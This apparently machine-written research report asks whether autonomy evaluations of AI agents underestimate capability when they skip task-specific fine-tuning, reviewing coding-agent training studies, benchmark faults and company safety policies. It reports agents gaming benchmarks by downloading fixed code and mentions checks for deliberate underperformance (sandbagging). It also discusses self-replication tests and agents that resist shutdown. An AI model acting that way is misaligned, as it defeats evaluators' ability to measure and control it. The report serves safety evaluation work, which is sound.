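Three studies used reinforcement learning on much smaller models that were already better agents. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a larger model write new tasks as their agent improved. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used existing tasks and focused on making training stable. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed the agent its first patch and the test output whenever that patch failed, let it try again, and trained it on both attempts.

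Of these experiments, *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to an autonomy suite. It trained a 106-billion-parameter model for PaperBench, in which an agent must replicate the results of a machine-learning paper and another model grades its work against a detailed list of criteria. A complete attempt can take about 12 hours. METR's suite also includes a paper-replication task.

| Study | Model | Test and scaffold | Before | After | Training |
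|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | 7.0% | 20.6% | 491 demonstrations from GPT-4o and Claude |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | 6.8% | 40.2% | 5,016 demonstrations from Claude |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | SWE-bench Verified, Leaf | 39.4% | 61.5% | Reinforcement learning |
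| Liufu and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | 27.9% | 41.7% | Reinforcement learning |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | SWE-bench Verified, Mini-SWE-Agent-Plus | 47.4% | 65.0% | Reinforcement learning |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | SWE-bench Verified, Mini-SWE-Agent-Plus | 56.2% | 65.7% | Reinforcement learning |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues | 106 billion | PaperBench, a modified version of its own scaffold | 38.6 | 62.6 | Demonstrations from Claude, then reinforcement learning |

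These gains range from about 10 to 33 points, and most are well above the 8 points in METR's study. An evaluation without fine-tuning could miss much of what models like these can learn to do.

Much of the gain on PaperBench may come from persistence, since an agent that stops after an hour and a half of a 12-hour task leaves most of the work undone, however skilled it is at research. The starting model, which had already been through general supervised fine-tuning, took about 115 turns per paper. After training on Claude's demonstrations, it took 733, and its score rose from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning added the remaining 6.7 points.

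#### How much depends on the scaffold

Three of the studies started with the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but its score before training ranged from 27.9% to 47.4%. The studies used different scaffolds and different limits on the length of each attempt. Kim and colleagues measured a score of just 8.3% in the first scaffold they tried. About 96% of the runs reached the turn limit, often because the model never took the special action that submits a patch. They then wrote a simpler scaffold, Leaf, which treats any reply without a tool call as the final answer, and the score rose to 37.2% without any training. A much larger model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 66.5% in both scaffolds.

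If an evaluator fine-tuned the small model in the first scaffold, much of the gain might come from learning how to submit a patch. A better scaffold would fix that with less effort, so it makes sense to improve the scaffold before measuring what training adds.

Training can also teach a model to use one scaffold particularly well. Kim and colleagues trained their model only in Leaf and tested it in mini-SWE-agent, where it has one tool instead of five. Its score there rose 12.6 points, from 43.8% to 56.4%, compared with a gain of 22.1 points in Leaf. The model had less room to improve in mini-SWE-agent because it started higher, but some of the extra gain in Leaf probably came from familiarity with its tools. Liufu and colleagues avoided this problem by training in OpenHands and testing in SWE-agent, which may be one reason their gain was smaller.

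### Faults in the benchmarks

Agents can score on some coding benchmarks without solving the task. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe two loopholes. A project's stored history can contain the later change that fixed the issue, and an agent with internet access can download the corrected code. In 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, the agent cheated in 19 under the default setting, which raised its score from 50% to 65%. After they removed the history and blocked outside connections, they found no cheating.

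They used the closed setting for all their own before-and-after scores, so these loopholes can't explain the gains. They also dropped 17 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, because isolation broke the grading or the task had some other defect. Kim and colleagues confirmed attempts to cheat in 2 to 3% of their agent's runs, but their scaffold had blocked all of them. Comparisons between studies with different precautions are less reliable than comparisons within a study.

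Both teams also used SWE-bench Verified to choose checkpoints, which tends to inflate the final score somewhat. Liu, Wang and colleagues reserved SWE-bench Pro for their final test. On one version, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 25.0% to 38.3% and the 9-billion-parameter model's from 31.9% to 39.6%. On another version, both gained more than 21 points. Fine-tuning therefore did improve the models, although the size of the gain depended heavily on the test.

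Faults in the training tasks can make a model look less capable than it is. Liu, Wang and colleagues checked 17,861 tasks from three public collections and found that in nearly a third of them a plausible but wrong patch would pass. They repaired the tests for most of these tasks and trained two copies of the same model on identical tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stricter ones. The copy trained with the stricter tests scored 59.1% after 200 steps. The other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps, even though it appeared to master its training tasks faster. An evaluator who used the original tests would therefore have underestimated the model, and the training curve would have looked good despite the problem.

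### Why the gains differ

#### Earlier agent training

A model with little practice as an agent makes many mistakes that a few hundred demonstrations can correct. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter model repeated the same action at least three times in a row in 29% of its attempts before fine-tuning and 24% after. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 40% to 21%.

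The developer's own training can bring much larger gains. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) lists a score of 17.6% on SWE-bench Verified for a general Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and 51.6% for the coding version of the same size. The scaffolds may have differed, so the 34-point difference is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with METR's finding that OpenAI's post-training mattered more than METR's later work on the agent.

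Once a model has had this training, further fine-tuning may add less. Some evidence for this comes from computer use. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) tested models on finding the right place on a screen, one step in operating a computer. Models that were already better after supervised fine-tuning gained less from reinforcement learning, because they had fewer errors left to correct. The small cybersecurity gain for gpt-oss, which OpenAI had trained extensively as an agent, is consistent with this.

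Among software agents the pattern is less clear. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that their smaller model gained 17.6 points and their larger one 9.5, and both scored about 65% after fine-tuning. But on the second version of SWE-bench Pro, the two models gained similar amounts, 21.8 and 21.4 points. The larger model could evidently still learn a good deal, so its lower gain on SWE-bench Verified may be due more to that benchmark than to the model. Pan and colleagues found that larger models gained more, but all of their models scored 7% or below before fine-tuning.

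A short round of fine-tuning doesn't fully make up for a lack of earlier training. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) compared two 30-billion-parameter base models, one of which had received extra training on agent data before any fine-tuning. When both were fine-tuned on the same data, that model scored about 6 points higher on average, and this held for each of three fine-tuning datasets. If a developer plans to add such training to its next model, fine-tuning the current one may not show how good the next will be.

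#### The match between training and test

Demonstrations help most when the training tasks resemble the test, although the differences can be small. Yang and colleagues compared four ways of inserting bugs, using 507 demonstrations for each. Undoing real changes to a project, which produces bugs most like those in SWE-bench, gave a score of 9.2%. Having a model rewrite a function from its description gave 8.8%, and changing the code by fixed rules gave 8.6%. Having a model deliberately introduce an error did noticeably worse, at 5.7%. The margins of error were about 1.5 to 2 points, so the first three methods were practically equal.

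Reinforcement learning also needs tasks of suitable difficulty. For most of their training, Kim and colleagues adjusted each new task until the current model solved it in about half of its attempts. Often they only had to change the description. In one example, the model never solved a task when the description was vague, always solved it when the description pointed to the faulty code, and solved it half the time when the description gave precise requirements but not the location of the faulty code.

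The first 300 of these tasks brought the model to 49.1%, only slightly better than the 48.0% it reached with 300 real tasks of suitable difficulty. The advantage came from writing new tasks for the improved model, which Kim and colleagues did four more times. By contrast, Liu, Wang and colleagues report that up to 1,500 real tasks selected for the original model produced a score of no more than 53.4%.

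Liu, Wang and colleagues doubt that new tasks are necessary. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 62.0% after training on 3,606 existing tasks with a more stable procedure, using about a sixth as many training attempts as FrogNano. Filtering the tasks and correcting their descriptions raised the score to 65.0%. They also tried two public training set-ups on a small set of tasks. With both, performance improved quickly at first, but training then became unstable. An evaluator using either set-up could have mistaken a fault in the training software for the limit of the model's ability.

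#### Demonstrations from a stronger model

In both of the large gains from supervised fine-tuning in the table, the model learned from a stronger one. Yang and colleagues trained their model to reach 40.2%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2% in the same scaffold. On PaperBench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 69.8, higher than the model that learned from it.

Pan and colleagues also tried to improve their model without a stronger model's help, and mostly failed. They added 868 successful attempts by their own fine-tuned model to the 491 demonstrations from GPT-4o and Claude, and trained the original model on the combined set. It scored 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 issues, compared with 15.3% after training on the 491 demonstrations alone. In a scaffold that led the model through a fixed series of steps, training on its own successes raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score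 only from 19.0% to 19.7%.

They suspected that better reinforcement learning or a stronger starting model would help, and the results from 2026 support this. None of that year's three software studies trained the agent to imitate a stronger model, but Kim and colleagues used a larger model to write their tasks, and Liu, Wang and colleagues used one with 27 billion parameters to check theirs.

A frontier developer may have no stronger model to learn from. The early results suggested that such a developer could gain little from fine-tuning without demonstrations from skilled people, but the later ones show that reinforcement learning can add 14 to 22 points to a small model without any demonstrations.

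Some of this gain may come from the agent becoming able to do new tasks, as well as from succeeding more often at tasks it could already do. Kim and colleagues found that their trained model kept its lead over the original when both had up to eight attempts at each task. In the 2025 study of mathematics and programming problems discussed earlier, by contrast, the untrained models overtook the trained ones as the number of attempts grew. Kim and colleagues' result is some evidence that fine-tuning can add new abilities, but eight attempts are too few to settle the matter.

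### Transfer to longer and different tasks

A suite whose longest tasks take a week or more can't supply many training examples of that length. Fine-tuning is therefore most useful to an autonomy evaluation if training on shorter tasks also improves performance on longer ones.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how far the gains from reinforcement learning extend. They trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five simple environments, including an online shop, a simulated household and a text version of Minecraft. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard shopping tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training it only on easy questions that require a search engine raised its score on hard ones only from 10.4 to 21.1.

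Easy and hard here refer to how often the untrained model succeeded, so a hard task isn't necessarily a long one. No test allowed more than 20 turns. The result shows that skills can carry over to harder versions of a familiar job, but it provides little evidence about work that lasts for days.

Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment used for training, but the average change in the other four was only between −3 and +7 points. Training the 7-billion-parameter model in a grid world cut its shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. Training in several environments in turn worked better, raising scores in each new environment with little loss in the earlier ones.

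Software agents had less trouble with a change of programming language. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models only on Python tasks, yet the models improved as much on the full second version of SWE-bench Pro as on its Python tasks alone. This may have gone better than the move from a grid world to a shop because the tools and the form of the work were the same in every language.

There are two direct attempts to train models on longer tasks. One of them, *h1* (2025), joined short reasoning problems into chains and gradually made the chains longer. The models improved on longer chains and on harder mathematics problems that they hadn't trained on. These problems don't require the model to use tools or recover from a mistake it made hours earlier.

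Liu, Ma and colleagues worked with real agent tasks. Reinforcement learning on complete attempts would have taken too long, so they stopped each attempt at a time limit, such as two hours, and raised the limit in stages. To fit Claude's long demonstrations into the model's context, they cut them into overlapping pieces, each beginning with the task and the paper to be replicated. They report that training for PaperBench also improved performance on four other benchmarks. But the four include bug fixing and terminal work, which take roughly a tenth as long as PaperBench, so this is mostly transfer from long tasks to shorter ones, while autonomy evaluations more often need transfer from short tasks to longer ones.

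#### What transfer does to a time horizon

Under METR's 2024 formula, fine-tuning lengthens a model's horizon more when the gains transfer across task lengths. The formula adds up the model's success rates at each level of task length to get a total, *L*, and the horizon is proportional to 4^*L*. Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 minutes. If fine-tuning raises its success rate by 20 percentage points at only one level, *L* rises by 0.2 and the horizon grows by a factor of 4^0.2, or about 1.3, to 53 minutes. If the same gain carries over to four levels, *L* rises by 0.8 and the horizon triples to about two hours.

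The model stays below METR's suggested threshold of one hour in the first case and ends up well above it in the second. An evaluator who knows only that training adds 20 points on tasks of one length can't tell which case applies without testing the trained model across the whole suite.

#### What training can take away

The same suite can also show when training makes a model worse. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' study, the smaller model reached its best score after 250 training steps, then lost 8.6 points over the next 200. The average training reward barely changed, because the procedure removed tasks that the model had mastered and kept counting them as solved. When the team retested some of these tasks, the success rate had fallen from about 95% to 85%, whereas the larger model forgot almost nothing.

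Supervised fine-tuning can cause similar losses. *PG-SFT* (2026) describes a training method that keeps an agent closer to its original behaviour. The method preserved more of the agent's skill on other tasks, but the agent did somewhat worse on the task it was learning. Long autonomous tasks may need both kinds of skill.

### Frontier models

None of these training studies reports before-and-after scores for a frontier model from 2026. The largest model in the table has 106 billion parameters, and METR's study used GPT-4. The results show that agent training can produce large gains, which can be hard to predict, but they don't give a figure that an evaluator could add to a current frontier model's score.

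The gain may be smaller for frontier models, because their developers already train them heavily with reinforcement learning, on coding tasks among others, which is much of what the open-weight studies did. In *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant guesses that the elicitation gap has shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4 for this reason. The participant thinks the gap may still be larger on messier tasks, whose results are hard to check.

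The same participant suggests bounding it by measuring how well the model does on tasks of the kind it trained on, and assuming that with better elicitation it would do equally well on messy ones. This is meant to be cautious, since messy tasks may be harder for reasons that no training would remove. The bound holds only if the model is already close to its limit on the familiar tasks. The open-weight results give some reason to doubt that, since those models still improved by 10 points or more on software tasks after their developers had finished training them. A developer could fine-tune a frontier model on one part of an autonomy suite and test it on the rest to see whether it also improves.

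## Why autonomy evaluations seldom use task-specific fine-tuning

Developers seldom report using task-specific fine-tuning in their evaluations. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what seven companies had published about their tests of dangerous capabilities. None of the seven reported task-specific fine-tuning in any domain.

| Company | Model versions tested | Task-specific fine-tuning |
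|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helpful-only model | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Helpful-only model | Not reported |
| Google DeepMind | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, xAI, Zhipu AI | No tests reported | No tests reported |

Three of the companies reported no tests, so the evidence comes from the other four. Even for those four, the lack of any mention of fine-tuning is only weak evidence that they didn't use it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* finds that companies often report results too vaguely to inform policy, and a company could have fine-tuned a model for a test without saying so. But OpenAI described its other elicitation in considerable detail. It gave its model 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, and on multiple-choice biology questions it counted the most common of 32 answers. A company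 that publishes such details would probably also mention fine-tuning.

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler found that only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions of its models, and he found limited evidence that it had done so. According to the discussion under his post, companies sometimes already have specialised versions of a model for their own use and don't seem to test those either. Testing such a version would require no extra training.

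### The record on autonomy

A later table from the Future of Life Institute covers eight companies and includes models from the second half of 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported testing whether a model could do AI research by itself. Anthropic varied the prompts and the length of the context. OpenAI gave its model a command line and graphics processors, and Google DeepMind used a standard scaffold from METR with minimal changes. All the elicitation the table describes for these tests involves prompts, tools and scaffolds, but the table has no entry for fine-tuning, so the companies may have done some that it doesn't list.

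Anthropic has continued to test helpful-only versions of its newer models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, it reports that the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run an influence campaign autonomously. According to Anthropic's card for an earlier model, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company had another model check 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for deliberate underperformance. The transcripts came from the final version, a helpful-only version and two partly trained versions. Testing several versions is good practice, but it doesn't show how much better any of them would do after training on similar tasks.

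METR's published time horizons also come from models as their developers trained them. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task, usually in its standard scaffold. In January 2026, METR (2026) added tasks, moved to new evaluation software and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, which METR takes as a sign that the old software's scaffold got slightly more out of them. METR describes no fine-tuning in this update.

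The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests on simplified versions of AI research and self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers. Success on the self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute warns that it may underestimate models' maximum capabilities, partly because it often has no access to fine-tuning interfaces.

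### How little the contrast between domains rests on

Biology and cybersecurity appear to be ahead of autonomy in task-specific fine-tuning mainly because of one study, OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. Before it, the companies in the July 2025 table reported none in biology or cybersecurity either. Other examples come from outside the companies that built the models, such as the Princeton study of hacking agents and the independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5. The UK AI Security Institute has also fine-tuned models to be more persuasive, and found that small models trained this way could rival larger and more expensive ones.

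All of these examples involve open-weight models, so the apparent difference between domains may be mostly a difference between open and closed models. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss because anyone could do the same after the release, and it had less reason to fine-tune a model whose weights it kept. The clearest evidence of a difference between domains is that OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement, even though it already had the weights, staff and training software. None of METR's six most urgent recommendations was to add a self-improvement run.

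Nothing about autonomy tests rules out fine-tuning. In its 2024 autonomy protocol, METR told evaluators to "Iterate on finetuning, prompting and scaffolding models" to improve their results on the development tasks. It expected them to write extra tasks for training. Ideally, the training tasks would differ from the development tasks about as much as the test suite differs from the real world, so that evaluators could see how well the gains carried over.

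METR's accompanying elicitation guidelines are less demanding. Evaluators may handle some failures by correcting the model by hand, so they can follow much of the guidance without training the model on any task from the domain. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation with the guidelines when it published them.

### Reasons that could justify the omission

Evaluators can justify leaving out fine-tuning by showing that the existing score is good enough for the decision, or that training would do more harm than good. Other reasons explain why they leave it out but don't reduce the uncertainty about the model's capability. For example, a training run may be too expensive, but it might still have raised the score.

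#### Earlier training as an agent

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave two reasons for leaving self-improvement out of the gpt-oss study. They wrote that the model was not close to High capability, and that "it is unlikely that incremental fine-tuning would substantially increase these agentic capabilities". If both claims are right, the omission is justified, because any gain from fine-tuning would be too small to bring the model to the High threshold.

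The second claim has some support. The team's hacking runs, which also trained the model to work in a terminal over many steps, barely raised its scores. METR's own work on its GPT-4 agent had also added much less than OpenAI's general post-training. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best outside scaffolds in late 2024 raised success on software tasks by almost 40% over a basic one, but that the gap has since shown signs of closing. Developers may now train models to do what the scaffolds used to add, though the institute says that other causes are possible, including a benchmark that has become too easy.

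Developers also have a commercial reason to make their models better agents, but not to make them better at dangerous biology. *Claude Opus 5*, a review by Mowshowitz, reports that the model's largest gains over its predecessor were in coding, computer use and long office work. The model was weaker than Anthropic's strongest models in offensive hacking and biological threats, partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training. An evaluator might therefore expect fine-tuning to add more in those two areas than in the everyday agent skills that Anthropic had tried hard to improve.

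This is a change from 2024, when METR said that companies usually trained models to be helpful assistants and that these models were poorly equipped to work alone for long periods. At the time, evaluators had to provide much of the agent training that developers now do themselves.

But autonomy suites also test abilities that companies don't sell, because no ordinary customer wants an agent that copies itself to new machines and resists attempts to shut it down. METR warned that skills more closely tied to threats might leave more room for easy improvement. Training for a commercial product also doesn't necessarily bring a model to its limit. The open-weight agents described in the previous section gained 10 points or more on software tasks after their developers had finished training them.

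Even a small improvement in reliability at each step can matter on long tasks. METR's protocol uses the average success rate, not the best of many attempts, because a dangerous agent would have to link dozens of routine tasks. If an agent has to complete 24 steps, succeeds at each one 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes the job about 8% of the time. At 97% per step, it finishes about 48% of the time. Fine-tuning often makes a model more reliable at things it can already do, so the gain on a long task may be much larger than the gain on each step.

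OpenAI's other claim, that the model was far from the threshold, was a judgement about one model in August 2025, and such judgements can go out of date quickly. In the same study, Wallace and colleagues described existing frontier models as solidly below High in both cybersecurity and self-improvement. About a year later, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. Models may not have advanced as far in self-improvement, but a developer that relies on distance from a threshold has to recheck that distance for every model.

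#### Closed weights

Outsiders can't freely fine-tune a model whose weights the developer keeps secure. METR accepts that fine-tuning by outsiders is not a concern if there are strong guarantees against theft of the weights, although users may still find better prompts and tools. Evaluators who only want to know what customers can do with the model can then reasonably limit themselves to the methods customers have.

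Developers can't easily guarantee that a model won't be stolen. METR's autonomy protocol explicitly includes the case of a thief who fine-tunes the stolen model to carry out harmful tasks autonomously. Customers may also be able to fine-tune the model through the developer's interface.

For autonomy, the more important objection is that closed weights don't stop the developer from fine-tuning its own model. A company that wants to speed up its research has the weights, suitable data and a strong incentive to make the model better at that work. The most relevant version of the model may be one the company uses only internally. Barnes argued in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023) that using a model inside a laboratory could be almost as risky as releasing it to everyone. She wanted companies to test a model before making it much more capable, as well as before releasing it. Closed weights are therefore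 a better reason to leave fine-tuning out of a biology evaluation than out of an evaluation of AI research ability.

Closed weights also do nothing about deliberate underperformance by the model, which, as explained earlier, is a separate reason for training it.

#### The danger of the training itself

Fine-tuning a model to be better at acquiring money or computers, or at copying itself, makes it more dangerous. When an interviewer raised this problem, Barnes said that her group, which later became METR, might in some cases be "the main people fine-tuning for nefariousness". The group was setting up a safety oversight board that would have to approve its experiments, so that researchers excited about a model would not make the decision alone.

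An agent fine-tuned for autonomy poses a partly different danger from a model fine-tuned in biology, which mainly gives advice that someone has to act on. The agent can act without a person deciding each step, and reinforcement learning would give it thousands of attempts with live tools. A mistake in isolating the test environment could therefore cause harm during training. Developers already restrict some ordinary tests for related reasons. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind left out two RE-Bench tasks because of security concerns about internet access.

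Barnes judged the risk by comparing it with what everyone else was doing. Most tasks in METR's suite are ordinary engineering and research work, and training on them produces agents much like those companies already sell. The case for caution is stronger when the task is to write a worm or evade shutdown. For such experiments, Barnes suggested harmless substitutes with the same structure. To learn whether training can remove a model's hidden malice, for example, researchers can have the model make hidden snide remarks and test whether training removes them.

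Training on a harmless substitute task reduces the risk but leaves the evaluator less certain that the result applies to the dangerous skill. Danger can justify limiting the training, isolating it more strictly or leaving out the worst tasks, but it doesn't justify treating the score without fine-tuning as an upper limit. It also explains little of the contrast with the gpt-oss study, because OpenAI deliberately made versions of that model that were more dangerous in biology and cybersecurity and kept their weights private.

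#### The measurement ceiling

Fine-tuning adds no information when a model already does better than the suite can measure. Suppose a suite has 30 long tasks and the model solves 29 of them before training. Training can add at most one success, however much it improves the model. If the last task has a faulty grader, the score can't rise at all.

METR's 2024 scale stops at seven levels, so a model that solves every task scores *L* = 7, which is a horizon of 4^7 / 60, or about 273 hours. A model that could work alone for a year would get the same score. METR's newer measure, the 50% time horizon, has no fixed maximum, but it becomes unreliable near the top. As Epoch AI explains, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model also solves most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the range of the data,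 and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot.

In January 2026, METR said that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and that it was prioritizing harder tests. Cybersecurity evaluations have had the same problem. According to the first part of Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, that model saturated Anthropic's hacking tests, scoring too high for them to measure further improvement.

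When a model already solves nearly every task in a suite, the developer can justifiably skip fine-tuning on that suite, but can't conclude that the model is below the threshold. If the suite is difficult enough that solving nearly all of it puts a model above the threshold, the original score is enough to make the tier decision. If the threshold requires more than the suite can test, neither the original score nor a higher one shows that the model is below it, and the developer needs harder tasks or another kind of evidence.

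This reason applies only to abilities on which the model's scores have reached the ceiling. A model might solve every well-specified software task and still fail at long research projects, and fine-tuning could be informative for those projects. Averaging both kinds of task into one score could hide this difference in performance.

### Reasons that only explain it

#### Too few long tasks

The suite in METR's 2024 protocol had only one or two tasks at its top two levels, which cover work of 16 to 256 hours. The January 2026 update increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, out of 228 in total. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

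An evaluator who follows the split described earlier might set aside eight of the 31 tasks for the final test and use 23 for training and development. If the trained model then solved four of the eight, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from roughly 20% to 80%. Repeating each task would show how consistently the model solved those eight, but the evaluator would still know little about how it would perform on other long tasks.

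Using long tasks for training leaves fewer for measuring a model's horizon, which can make the estimate less precise. When METR increased the number of long tasks in its suite from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Other changes to the suite contributed, but an evaluator who used half of the long tasks for training might lose much of that improvement.

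Training on similar tasks can also make the result harder to interpret. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, and that their topics were public. A developer could raise the measured horizon by training on those topics, even without meaning to, but the gain might not extend to other work of the same length.

These are good reasons not to train on the suite itself, but weaker reasons not to fine-tune at all, because evaluators can get training tasks elsewhere. Researchers have generated thousands of software tasks automatically, and frontier developers have their own training environments. An evaluator could train on those, or on short tasks, and keep every long task for the final test. A large gain would show that the score before fine-tuning was too low, though a lack of gain would be ambiguous, because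 the training might not have carried over to the test tasks.

Writing more long tasks is slow because it is easy to get them wrong. While preparing the new suite, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53 others, typically because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or ways for a model to gain points without doing the work. Reinforcement learning would repeatedly reward a model for exploiting such faults, so training tasks need as much checking as test tasks.

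#### Demonstrations that take days

Supervised fine-tuning needs demonstrations of good work, and an expert needs days to produce one for a task that lasts days. The software study by Pan and colleagues used 491 demonstrations. Producing that many for 32-hour tasks would take people about 15,700 hours, or nearly eight years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, this would cost about $1.6 million before any training. These people would also need expertise. The people whose working times METR measures have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

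A stronger model can write demonstrations much more cheaply than people can. KLong, which trained an agent to replicate research papers, used examples from Claude. But the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to copy. It could train on its own model's successes, but these are least common on the longest tasks.

However, an evaluator who wants to bring out an ability the model is hiding may not need hundreds of examples. The password-locked experiments suggest that a handful of good demonstrations can be enough. Those experiments used short answers rather than days of work, so ten demonstrations might not be enough here, but ten of 32 hours each would cost about $32,000 at the same hourly rate, which is low enough to try. The scarcity of demonstrations is a more serious obstacle when the aim is to find out how much the model could learn.

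#### Late rewards

Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but it does need a score for each attempt. On a long task, the model may take hundreds of actions and receive a single score at the end. A simple training method then gives every action the same credit or blame, so if one bad decision makes an attempt fail, the sensible steps are blamed too. If every attempt fails, the model usually learns nothing, as the earlier calculation for *G* attempts showed.

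Long attempts also slow training. Attempts within one pass can run at the same time, but the next pass has to wait for the updated model. Ten passes take at least five days if each attempt takes 12 hours, and at least 20 days if each takes 48 hours. Twenty days is about as long as the 14 business days OpenAI allowed for acting on outside advice about gpt-oss.

Feedback on longer tasks is both slower and more expensive. METR notes that the cost of finding out whether an attempt was good is mostly proportional to the cost of having a person or model do the task. This could limit models themselves, since a developer that can afford a million scored attempts at a five-minute task can afford far fewer at a week-long one.

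Evaluators can give the model feedback sooner through partial credit or, as in KLong, through time limits that start short and grow. But partial credit can also reward a model for collecting points without progressing on the whole task, so someone has to check the transcripts. Late rewards make a failed training run hard to interpret, because the model might still have more to learn.

#### Cost

Suppose an evaluator trains a model by reinforcement learning on 200 tasks, lets it make 16 attempts at each task and goes through the whole set ten times. That makes 200 × 16 × 10 = 32,000 runs. The price depends mainly on how long each run takes:

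| Cost of one run | 32,000 training runs | Eight test runs on each of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $160,000 | $9,120 |
| $100 | $3.2 million | $182,400 |

The prices per run are invented for illustration. The last column gives the cost of one evaluation on METR's January 2026 suite, with the eight runs per task that Epoch AI describes. That evaluation takes 1,824 runs, so the training takes about 17 times as many. The evaluator also has to pay to compute the weight updates, build the tasks and test the model again.

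Long tasks could cost far more than $100 a run. METR recommends giving the model a budget of at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For an eight-hour task and a person paid $100 an hour, that is $1,600 per attempt, and 32,000 attempts would cost about $51 million. The total could be lower, because METR lets evaluators stop early on hard tasks if the model is obviously unlikely to succeed, and evaluators could also drop tasks the model has already mastered.

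METR wanted its whole protocol to take about a month and cost a few million dollars, and elsewhere in the document it uses a limit of $2 million. It estimated that a company running ten evaluations a year would spend $20 million, and worried that a much higher cost would be a significant expense for the smallest frontier laboratories. A training run at $5 per attempt fits easily within the $2 million limit, but at $100 per attempt the training alone exceeds it.

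A cost of $3.2 million could be enough to rule out fine-tuning for an outside group with a few researchers, but it is a weaker excuse for a large developer. Even the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss had a seven-figure computing budget. A developer could also spend less by first training on a small set of short tasks and continuing only if the score rose.

#### Access to models

Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune the models that matter most. In 2023, Barnes hoped her group would eventually train a model and see how it performed, instead of correcting its mistakes by hand. More than two years later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested more than 30 frontier systems, still often lacked access to fine-tuning interfaces. When an interface is available, it may offer only supervised fine-tuning, as the one METR had for GPT-4 did. This restriction rules out most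 of the methods that have worked best for agents since then.

Correcting mistakes by hand can partly make up for this. Barnes said this correction adds a margin of error, because the safety judgement no longer depends on the model making one particular mistake. But if the model loses track of a project after several hours, the person correcting it may end up doing the difficult part of the task.

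None of this applies to developers. They have the weights, and many have large teams that use reinforcement learning every day. Outsiders could instead check the developer's work, as METR did for gpt-oss. OpenAI carried out five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation. Barnes proposed giving auditors more control by providing them with the base model and a budget for improving it, and having them evaluate the improved version.

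Outside evaluators can also study open-weight models without anyone's permission. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in late 2025 that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones; the higher figure came from METR's time-horizon tasks. An evaluator could fine-tune a strong open model on short agent tasks and measure its time horizon before and after. This would show how much the training adds to a model less than a year behind the frontier, though not the exact gain for a closed model.

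## What company frameworks, standards and laws require

Whether developers fine-tune their own models for an autonomy evaluation depends partly on their commitments and legal obligations. Most of these commitments are in frontier safety policies, in which a company sets capability thresholds and describes the safeguards it will apply to models that reach them. METR proposed such policies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025.

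### Elicitation in company policies

By METR's count, seven of the twelve companies state that they intend to run evaluations in a way that doesn't underestimate what a model can do. Only five of the seven also list automated AI research or advanced autonomy among the threats they cover:

| Threats covered | Intends to bring out full capabilities | No such intention counted |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research or advanced autonomy | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon | Magic |
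| Loss of control, with no separate entry for AI research | None | Naver, xAI |
| Neither | Meta, G42 | Cohere, NVIDIA |

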